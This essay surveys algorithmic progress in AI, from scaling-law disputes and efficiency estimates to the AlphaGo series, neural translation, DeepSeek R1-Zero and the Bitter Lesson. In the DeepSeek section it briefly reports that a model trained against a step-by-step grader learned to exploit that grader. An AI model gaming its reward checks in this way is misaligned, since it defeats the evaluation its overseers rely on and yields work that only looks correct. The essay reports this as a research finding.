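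*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In its best fit, the number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of training text grew as only C^0.27. With ten times more compute, a developer following this advice would use a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more text. The largest models of the next two years followed roughly this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but their developers trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

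Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached a different answer. They estimated the best balance between model size (N) and training text (D) in three ways. They found which training runs had the lowest loss at each level of compute, varied model size at a fixed compute budget, and fitted an equation to all the final losses. All three methods implied that N and D should grow at nearly the same rate, close to C^0.5. Ten times more compute should therefore go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times more text.

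Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. A model usually reaches its best loss if the learning rate has fallen to a low value by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length. On this account, readings taken partway through a long run, while the learning rate was still high, made short training look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues add that many of the 2020 models were very small, and that the relationship curves slightly at larger scales. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later reproduced both rules and traced the difference to other causes, namely how Kaplan and colleagues counted the compute of a model's last layer, how slowly they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how they tuned the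 optimiser. Porian and colleagues also found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on over four times as much text, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Developers now often go far beyond 20 because a smaller model takes less compute to run after training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites several other studies which also found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, though one of them suggests that higher-quality text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

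To turn the correction into an efficiency gain, Gundlach and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted equation for loss:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69.

They put the N and D that the Kaplan rule recommends for a given budget into their formula, and calculated how much less compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss. The estimated saving grows with scale, from about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7× at 10^23. The mistake wasted very little compute in small experiments, which helps explain why it took two years to find.

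### Putting the total together

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute budget they use for 2023. (The largest models were well beyond this scale. GPT-3 had already used over 20 times as much compute in 2020.) Since the individual gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
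|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, balanced by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The split between them is somewhat artificial, because the LSTMs in this comparison already had a sensible balance of model size and data. A well-balanced Transformer is about 1,300 times more efficient than a well-balanced LSTM, and the Kaplan rule only determines how much of that gain developers missed until 2022.

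Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a gain of only about 7×, or roughly a fifth of all the progress they measured. They used a single multiplier for models of all sizes, but an advantage that grows with compute is far greater in the largest models.

The total is very uncertain because nobody has trained an LSTM near this scale. The largest LSTM runs used around 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends their curve by five orders of magnitude. Changing the measured gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the observed loss at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000× it was meant to explain, but the uncertainty is too large for this to be strong confirmation.

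The LSTMs may also have been tuned less well. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates separately for each type of network, but researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, plain gradient descent seemed inherently much worse than Adam for training Transformers until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

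There may also be more than two scale-dependent innovations. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of many sub-networks process each token, so the model can have many more parameters without much more arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20, both rising with compute. A commenter in the forum discussion *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* explained that many comparisons underestimate the gain because they give both kinds of model the same amount of text, while mixture-of-experts models need several times more tokens per active parameter than ordinary ones.

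The exact total and the number of large ideas therefore remain open. Still, it seems more likely than not that a few changes that work better at scale produced most of the improvement in loss up to 2023, and that the many smaller refinements added fairly little.

### How one change can look like steady progress

Suppose that in 2018 every developer switches to a method that is 10 times more efficient than the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and whose advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. After that, nobody improves the method, but developers use 10 times more compute every two years.

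| Year | Training compute | Gain over the old method | Gain over the method of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10^20 FLOP | 10× | 1× |
| 2020 | 10^21 FLOP | 20× | 1× |
| 2022 | 10^22 FLOP | 40× | 1× |
| 2024 | 10^23 FLOP | 80× | 1× |

Efficiency improves by 41% a year for six years when measured against the old method, but doesn't improve at all when measured against the 2018 method. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who reported only the 41% could easily conclude that someone was inventing something new every year. If developers stopped increasing compute in 2022, the apparent progress would stop then too.

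Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real architectures. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a reference method and a scale.

It is less certain that this effect distorted the 2024 estimate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the estimate is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter replied that the data include many models from after 2018, of different sizes and dates, so a good statistical fit should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. That is right in principle, but the largest models are also mostly the newest, and the fitted equation assumes the same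 scaling exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, so the fit probably does not separate the two effects cleanly.

The amount of progress available at a fixed scale is much smaller. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× along the historical path of rising compute with 155× if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Even the 155× comes almost entirely from the Transformer. (What this implies for automated research is the subject of a later section.)

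### The case for better data

Beren Millidge instead attributes most of the gains to better data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training text included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

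This is suggestive, but Millidge says he lacks detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with compute held fixed, to see whether design or data made more difference. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment a year later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

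Switching from 2019 data to 2025 data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, to multiplying it by 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. But their joint estimate is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas fully independent gains would multiply to 44×. As in the ablations, the improvements appear to help less in combination than their separate effects would suggest.

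These results need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who allow only about 3× for data, because the two studies cover different periods and measure progress differently. Patel and Han start in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their period excludes the largest architectural gain. They also measure benchmark scores, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure loss on a fixed kind of text. A dataset full of textbook explanations can make a model much better at exam questions while barely improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Better data are therefore a poor explanation for the 2024 estimate, which used loss, but a much better one for the higher rates researchers have since found with benchmarks.

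The effect of data may also change with scale. The choice of training text matters a lot for a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Even GPT-3, in 2020, took about 30,000 times more compute than Patel and Han's largest runs, and they accept that their result might not hold at the frontier. They also think FLOP savings understate what model research achieved, since much of it went into keeping very large training runs stable and within memory limits. Such improvements let developers use more compute but have little effect in a small experiment.

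Distillation can save especially large amounts of training compute. According to the Epoch AI newsletter essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of over 30×, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Byrnes suspects that distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models at a given quality, which one study put at about 3× a year. A commenter objected that distillation should give one large gain when developers first adopt it, and nothing afterwards. Byrnes replied that the larger models being distilled keep improving. If a developer can distil last year's best model into 100 billion parameters, a better model this year might allow the same quality in 40 billion. This seems right, and it means that distillation can lower costs year after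 year even if the technique itself doesn't improve.

The line between data and algorithms isn't always clear, either. The same commenter pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that generated all its training data by playing against itself. Those games were data, but they existed only because of the algorithm. For models that learn from their own attempts at mathematics or programming problems, there may be no meaningful way to say what share of the gain came from data.

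### Byrnes's accounting and the nanochat comparison

Byrnes tried to break down the progress in language models since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. For changes to the core learning algorithm, he allows about 2–3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the small refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2× for everything they left out. Multiplied together, these come to a little under 10×, or about 30% a year.

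He puts other advances in separate categories. Some make it practical to process very long documents, and he considers these important but can't quantify them. Others are optimisations for particular hardware, which can save a lot of money but are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. He also treats better data and new abilities, such as long step-by-step reasoning, separately.

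The 10× figure is a rough judgement. Byrnes put it at 3–5× in the first version of the essay and raised it after commenters supplied examples he had missed. One of them listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2×. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques matter, but that the paper only covers the period up to mid-2023.

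As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. By Karpathy's estimate, training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's chips for a week and cost about $43,000. Nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100s and costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down as follows:

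- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from optimisations
- 8× from better data

The four factors multiply to 600, but only the total is an observation. Byrnes chose the factors to fit it, and many other combinations would fit equally well. The check shows that his accounting is possible, which is about all he claims for it. Patel and Han's experiment offers somewhat better support, because they trained models and got 3.7× for model recipes and 12.0× for data, close to his 5× and 8×.

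The comparison also puts a limit on how fast this kind of progress has been. Without hardware's contribution, the saving is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, and without optimisations as well, it is 1.7× a year. This is slower than most of the estimates in the previous section, although nanochat is tiny and would gain little from improvements that only help large models.

### Amodei's 4× a year

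Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees many unpublished results and has given a much higher figure. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (2×) and occasionally very large (10×). His team estimated in 2020 that progress in algorithms was worth about 1.68× a year, and he guessed that the current rate was "maybe ~4x/year".

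Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Over seven years, 4× a year comes to about 16,000×, nearly all of it after the Transformer arrived. He suspects that some of the multipliers include gains also counted as growth in compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of the theoretical capacity of its chips. It buys many more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might reasonably call this a 1.5× improvement, but over the whole period utilisation hasn't changed. Anyone who multiplies that 1.5× by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice.

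Public figures on utilisation fit this explanation. Values that a commenter collected for large training runs between 2019 and 2025 range from 30% to 55%, with no clear upward trend. A great deal of engineering has apparently gone into keeping utilisation at the same level.

Still, the charge is only partly convincing. Amodei was guessing the rate in 2025, and several commenters pointed out that he never said it had been 4× for seven years. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up so much, since the easiest improvements should have come first, but the number of researchers has also grown enormously. Amodei also says that the 1.68× left out efficiency and hardware, and he gives his new guess in the next sentence, so the 4× probably includes both. If so, it measures how much more a developer gets for each dollar and isn't comparable with estimates based on FLOP. It could be multiplied by growth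 in spending, but multiplying it by growth in compute would count hardware improvements twice.

Outsiders can't tell how many large multipliers the companies have kept to themselves. This is hard to work out even when a developer publishes a detailed paper, as with Gopher. According to one of Byrnes's commenters, Gopher matches the scores of two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute, even though its developers used the inefficient Kaplan balance. The commenter found no technique in the paper to explain this and took it as a sign of unexplained algorithmic skill. Byrnes noted that Gopher's developers had about 20 times more text from books, and thought that better data could be the reason. Nobody outside DeepMind can test which explanation is right, because the dataset isn't public.

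## When has a simpler method replaced a complicated one?

Most of the improvements behind the measured gains replaced one component with a better one. For example, AdamW replaced plain gradient descent, which left the training recipe about as complicated as before. It is rarer for a method to lose parts and still work at least as well. The best-documented case is the game of Go, for which DeepMind published four programs between 2016 and 2019, each with less built-in knowledge than the one before. Other cases come from machine translation, training reasoning models and solving small visual puzzles. Chess and recommender systems show how the expectation that a simpler method will replace a complicated one can fail.

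### Go, from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. No computer can examine every continuation, so a program has to pick out promising moves and judge positions without playing them to the end.

AlphaGo used several separately trained parts for this. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the following pipeline:

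1. Train a policy network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move. It got 57% right.
2. Train a cruder "rollout" policy on small patterns of stones. It got only 24% right, but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.
3. Improve a copy of the policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself.
4. Train a value network to predict the winner, using 30 million positions from separate games of self-play.
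5. Combine these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search.

The search explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of that move so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Early on, the search therefore favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, and later it favours moves with high average evaluations. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that the rollout policy played to the end.

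In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, using 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-designed input features, the rollouts and one of the two networks. In the version that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues present in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single network receives the positions of the stones and outputs both move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. It starts with random weights and plays against itself, with the tree search choosing the moves. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

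(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual winner, π is the search's distribution over moves, and the last term discourages large weights. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

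It is tempting to credit the whole improvement to the removal of human knowledge, but DeepMind had also built an intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, which makes that hard to believe. Master had the new network design and training algorithm but kept the human games, hand-designed features and rollouts. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, the ratings were:

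| Program | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (the version that beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master was already 1,119 points above Lee. Only the remaining 327 points could come from dropping the human material, and even those may partly reflect differences in training. A separate experiment on the network design helps explain the larger gap. Replacing the older network with a residual network, a deeper design borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points. That change improved a component without simplifying the system. Merging the two networks into one did simplify it, and added about 600 more points.

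The order of the changes mattered too. In the original AlphaGo, the version that combined the value network with rollouts won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of them. Removing the rollouts in 2015 would have made the program worse. They became unnecessary only after other parts of the program improved.

The figure of 4 TPUs also excludes the computation used for training. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, that is roughly 12 years of searching, or about 1,500 searches running at once for three days. The 40-day run used 29 million games.

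### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still had some knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so the program trained on eight versions of each position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped this trick because it doesn't work for chess. AlphaZero also dropped the requirement that each new network beat the previous best before generating training games. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the amount of random exploration depended on the typical number of legal moves.

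Stockfish 8, the chess program AlphaZero faced, had far more parts, and AlphaZero used none of those described here. Stockfish scored positions by combining features its developers had chosen for material, pawn structure, king safety and much else. It searched with alpha-beta, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and used further rules to decide which lines to cut short and which to extend. It could also use a book of openings and a database of solved endgames.

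| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. But its training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to over two years on one chip.

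AlphaZero still used some knowledge of each game. It was given the complete rules, and its designers arranged the input as a stack of board-shaped grids, with 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. They also trained a new network for each game. The book *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so only the training procedure is general.

MuZero removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them in three places: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a model that learns from experience. It has three connected parts:

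- A representation function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go.

Training only requires that MuZero's hidden state lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and outcomes, so the state doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the current position, but not for positions further down the search tree.

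MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training in each board game. AlphaZero had used 5,000 for self-play, but MuZero's chips were a later generation, so the drop in number doesn't show how much computation was saved. MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games, where its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the best earlier method. It failed completely at some games, scoring zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

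MuZero is simpler than AlphaZero only in having less built-in knowledge, and its description is longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues had to add the dynamics function, rescale the training signal at two points to keep it stable, and, for Atari, select past experience for training according to how badly the network had predicted it. A variant called Reanalyze revisits old games with the latest network to learn more from each one. Some complexity had therefore returned within two years of AlphaZero, but the new method could handle many more tasks.

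### One network for translation

Before 2016, Google Translate used phrase-based translation. The system matched up words in millions of translated sentence pairs, then extracted a large table of phrases and their likely translations. A separate language model scored the fluency of the output, other components scored changes in word order, and a search program combined all the scores. Statistical methods had already replaced most of the grammar written by linguists, but people still designed the division of translation into these stages.

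In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le replaced the stages of a translation system with two LSTMs trained together. One converted the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other generated the translation from it. On English-to-French translation, five such pairs working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline. The best existing system scored 37.0, so the simpler method was competitive but not yet the best.

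Neural translation was clearly ahead by 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that their network made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based system when people compared translations of isolated, fairly simple sentences. Training it for English to French took about six days on 96 GPUs. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. The 500 lines don't include TensorFlow, the large software library they rely on, but other projects share that library, and the translation team no longer had to maintain most of the old code.

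By then the network was more elaborate than the 2014 version. It had eight layers on each side, attention between them, a scheme for splitting rare words into pieces, and corrections to stop the output from being too short or skipping part of the source.

Neural translation also needed more data. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles trained phrase-based and neural systems on increasing amounts of English–Spanish text. With about 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 on BLEU and the neural one 1.6. Once the training text reached about 24 million words, the neural system scored higher. So phrase-based translation was still the better choice at the time for languages with little translated text.

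### Rewarding only the final answer

By 2024, two proposals for teaching language models to reason were popular, and both required extra components. One was to train a second model to grade every step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train such a model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The other was to use tree search over possible lines of reasoning, as AlphaGo did over possible moves.

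DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used neither for the model R1-Zero, which it introduced in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a pre-trained language model and repeated a short loop:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer and sample a group of solutions.
2. Score each solution with fixed rules: whether the final answer is right, and whether the reasoning is in the required format.
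3. Compute each solution's advantage, (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group), where r is its score.
4. Change the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely.

PPO, an earlier and widely used algorithm, trains another network to estimate what score to expect. This method uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network either.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when its most common answer among many attempts was used. Its solutions also grew much longer, although no rule required this.

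DeepSeek had tried the more complicated methods without success. When it graded each step of the model's reasoning, it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. Tree search was difficult because a text can be continued in an enormous number of ways. These are one team's failures, and DeepSeek cautioned that they don't prove the methods can't work. They are still informative, because the team had every reason to want the methods to succeed.

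R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek therefore added a first stage with several thousand worked examples, a reward for keeping to one language, another stage with about 800,000 selected examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so most of the mathematical ability came from the simple loop, and much of what DeepSeek added made the model more pleasant to use.

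The loop also depended on a base model that took a lot of compute to train. DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual 6 × N × D formula. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, that model reached only 47.0% on AIME. It reached 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's written solutions.

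### Two small networks for grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues built a network with just 27 million parameters for this and similar tasks. The brain partly inspired its design, which had two modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly. They reported that it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than several large language models of the time.

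ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, measured a score of 32% on its hidden puzzles. It also found that an ordinary Transformer of similar size did nearly as well in the same training setup. Most of the benefit came from passing the answer through the network repeatedly, so that each pass could correct the previous one.

Jolicoeur-Martineau went much further in *Less is More* (2025). The Tiny Recursive Model has one two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers, updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats. It drops the earlier model's second module, the analogy with the brain, and a mathematical approximation that had shortened the training calculation. Accuracy rose from 40% to 45% on ARC-AGI-1, from 5% to 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and from 55% to 87% on difficult Sudoku puzzles.

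The tiny network is impressive for its size, but it replaced another tiny network, and neither is a rival to a general language model. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate models for the different puzzle types, and the ARC training set included many altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids rotated or the colours swapped. These copies add hand-built knowledge to the data, because a person has to know that such changes leave the puzzle's logic intact. Large models are also now far more accurate. In ARC Prize's July 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

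### Where the complicated method survived

AlphaZero's victory suggested that hand-designed chess search was finished. Chess programmers instead kept the search and replaced the evaluation.

Silver and colleagues list several programs that had already paired a learned evaluation with alpha-beta search before 2017, such as Giraffe, which played at about the level of an international master, and DeepChess, which reached grandmaster level. None of their evaluations could compete with the best hand-written ones, which were much faster to compute. Silver and colleagues also offered a reason to prefer AlphaZero's search. It averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel, while alpha-beta can carry the single worst error up to the final decision.

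In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network, originally designed for shogi programs, that reuses most of its calculations from one position to the next and runs quickly on an ordinary CPU. Its developers removed the old hand-written evaluation in 2023 but kept alpha-beta and its many pruning rules. Stockfish has since won most of the major computer championships, usually ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. So learning replaced hand-built knowledge of what makes a good position, but hand-built search has remained in use for several years. Complexity is also unusually easy to maintain in chess, because programmers can test each small rule in many thousands of games.

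Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, shows how weak comparisons can mislead. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple older methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven when properly tuned. The seventh beat those methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The simpler methods had been better all along, but researchers had put much less effort into tuning them than into tuning the new ones. The same bias could easily exaggerate the benefit of a new simple method.

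Meanwhile, language model training has gained stages. GPT-3 came mostly from one pre-training run, InstructGPT added training on human feedback, and R1 went through four stages after pre-training. Developers also wrap the finished model in a harness, software that gives it tools, manages its memory and selects its next input.

Harnesses sometimes become simpler. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 specially designed commands for viewing and editing files, and it fixed 12.5% of the software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark. The best earlier result without such interaction was 3.8%. A year later, the same group released a version of about 100 lines that used only ordinary shell commands. With a newer model, it solved about 65% of a checked subset of SWE-bench. The scores aren't comparable because both the model and the problems changed, but the special commands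 had compensated for a weakness that later models mostly didn't have, much as rollouts had compensated for weaknesses in AlphaGo's value network.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known general claim about such cases, which is that general methods that make use of growing computation win in the long run, "and by a large margin". Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a method based on search or learning, with much more compute, overtakes it. He argues that this happens because available compute seems roughly fixed during the few years a research project usually lasts, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a longer period, compute becomes so much cheaper that the added knowledge matters little or gets in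 the way.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The Go programs fit his account very well, including MuZero, which appeared eight months after his essay. Translation and R1-Zero also fit.

Sutton's chess example is less clear-cut. He presents Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a victory for a simpler approach based on massive search. Silver and colleagues, however, contrast AlphaGo with Deep Blue because Deep Blue relied on a handcrafted evaluation function. Both descriptions are fair, since Deep Blue was simpler than programs that tried to reason about chess as people do but more complicated than AlphaZero. Because the same program can count as the general method in one decade and the hand-built one in the next, Sutton's lesson is hard to use in advance. It is a guide to which of two methods should win once compute has grown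 enough, but it offers little guidance on how much is enough or whether a better general method exists.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He thinks general methods still depend on human design, only in different places. His main example is the convolutional network, the standard type for images in 2019, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He says that learning this from scratch would take many times more compute. People also choose the architecture, training procedure, data and labels. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out, and he wants to compare methods by everything they use, including electricity and the money that puts large training runs beyond most universities.

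The case histories largely support his factual claim. AlphaGo Zero used convolutional layers, which suit a grid, and DeepSeek's engineers had to find problems with checkable answers and write rules to check them. The Tiny Recursive Model depends on someone knowing which changes leave a puzzle the same.

However, Brooks treats all human design as one quantity, which seems to miss that design has moved from knowledge of one task to learners that many tasks can share. A rule about pawn structure only helps with chess, while the residual network came from image recognition and also worked for Go, chess, shogi and Atari. This change can greatly reduce the total effort per task, even though people still do plenty of design. Brooks's argument is strongest where the work doesn't transfer, as with collecting and labelling a new dataset for every problem.

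A commenter on his essay suggested a useful middle position, which is to build in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not right ones. The image symmetry in Brooks's example is such a constraint, because it is true of photographs. Some human advice about good Go moves was wrong, so building it in could rule out good moves. AlphaGo Zero eventually settled on corner sequences that professionals had not known.

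Sutton chose his own examples, so they don't establish how general the pattern is. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* mentions two more systematic studies. One looked at 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found that the field had largely followed the lesson. The other compared methods in reinforcement learning and found that general techniques for stabilising neural network training helped significantly more than techniques specific to the field. Both studies support the trend, but they come from fields where data is plentiful or simulation is easy. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks where the boundary of such problems lies and what would work beyond it. Low-resource translation fell outside that boundary in 2017, and judging by Stockfish, chess search still does.

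### What became simpler, and what had to exist first

Every change in the table below reduced the number of hand-built parts, but the changes differ on the other three senses of "simpler".

| Change | Shorter description | Fewer hand-built parts | Less compute | Less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes for playing, probably not for training | No human games, but millions of self-played ones |
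| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Slightly | Yes | No clear saving | No: 21 million games of Go, against 4.9 million in the three-day run |
| AlphaZero to MuZero | No | Yes | Unclear | Not for board games |
| Phrase-based to neural translation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Step-by-step grading to R1-Zero | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Far fewer human judgements |
| Hierarchical to Tiny Recursive Model | Yes | Yes | Not clearly, despite fewer parameters | About the same |

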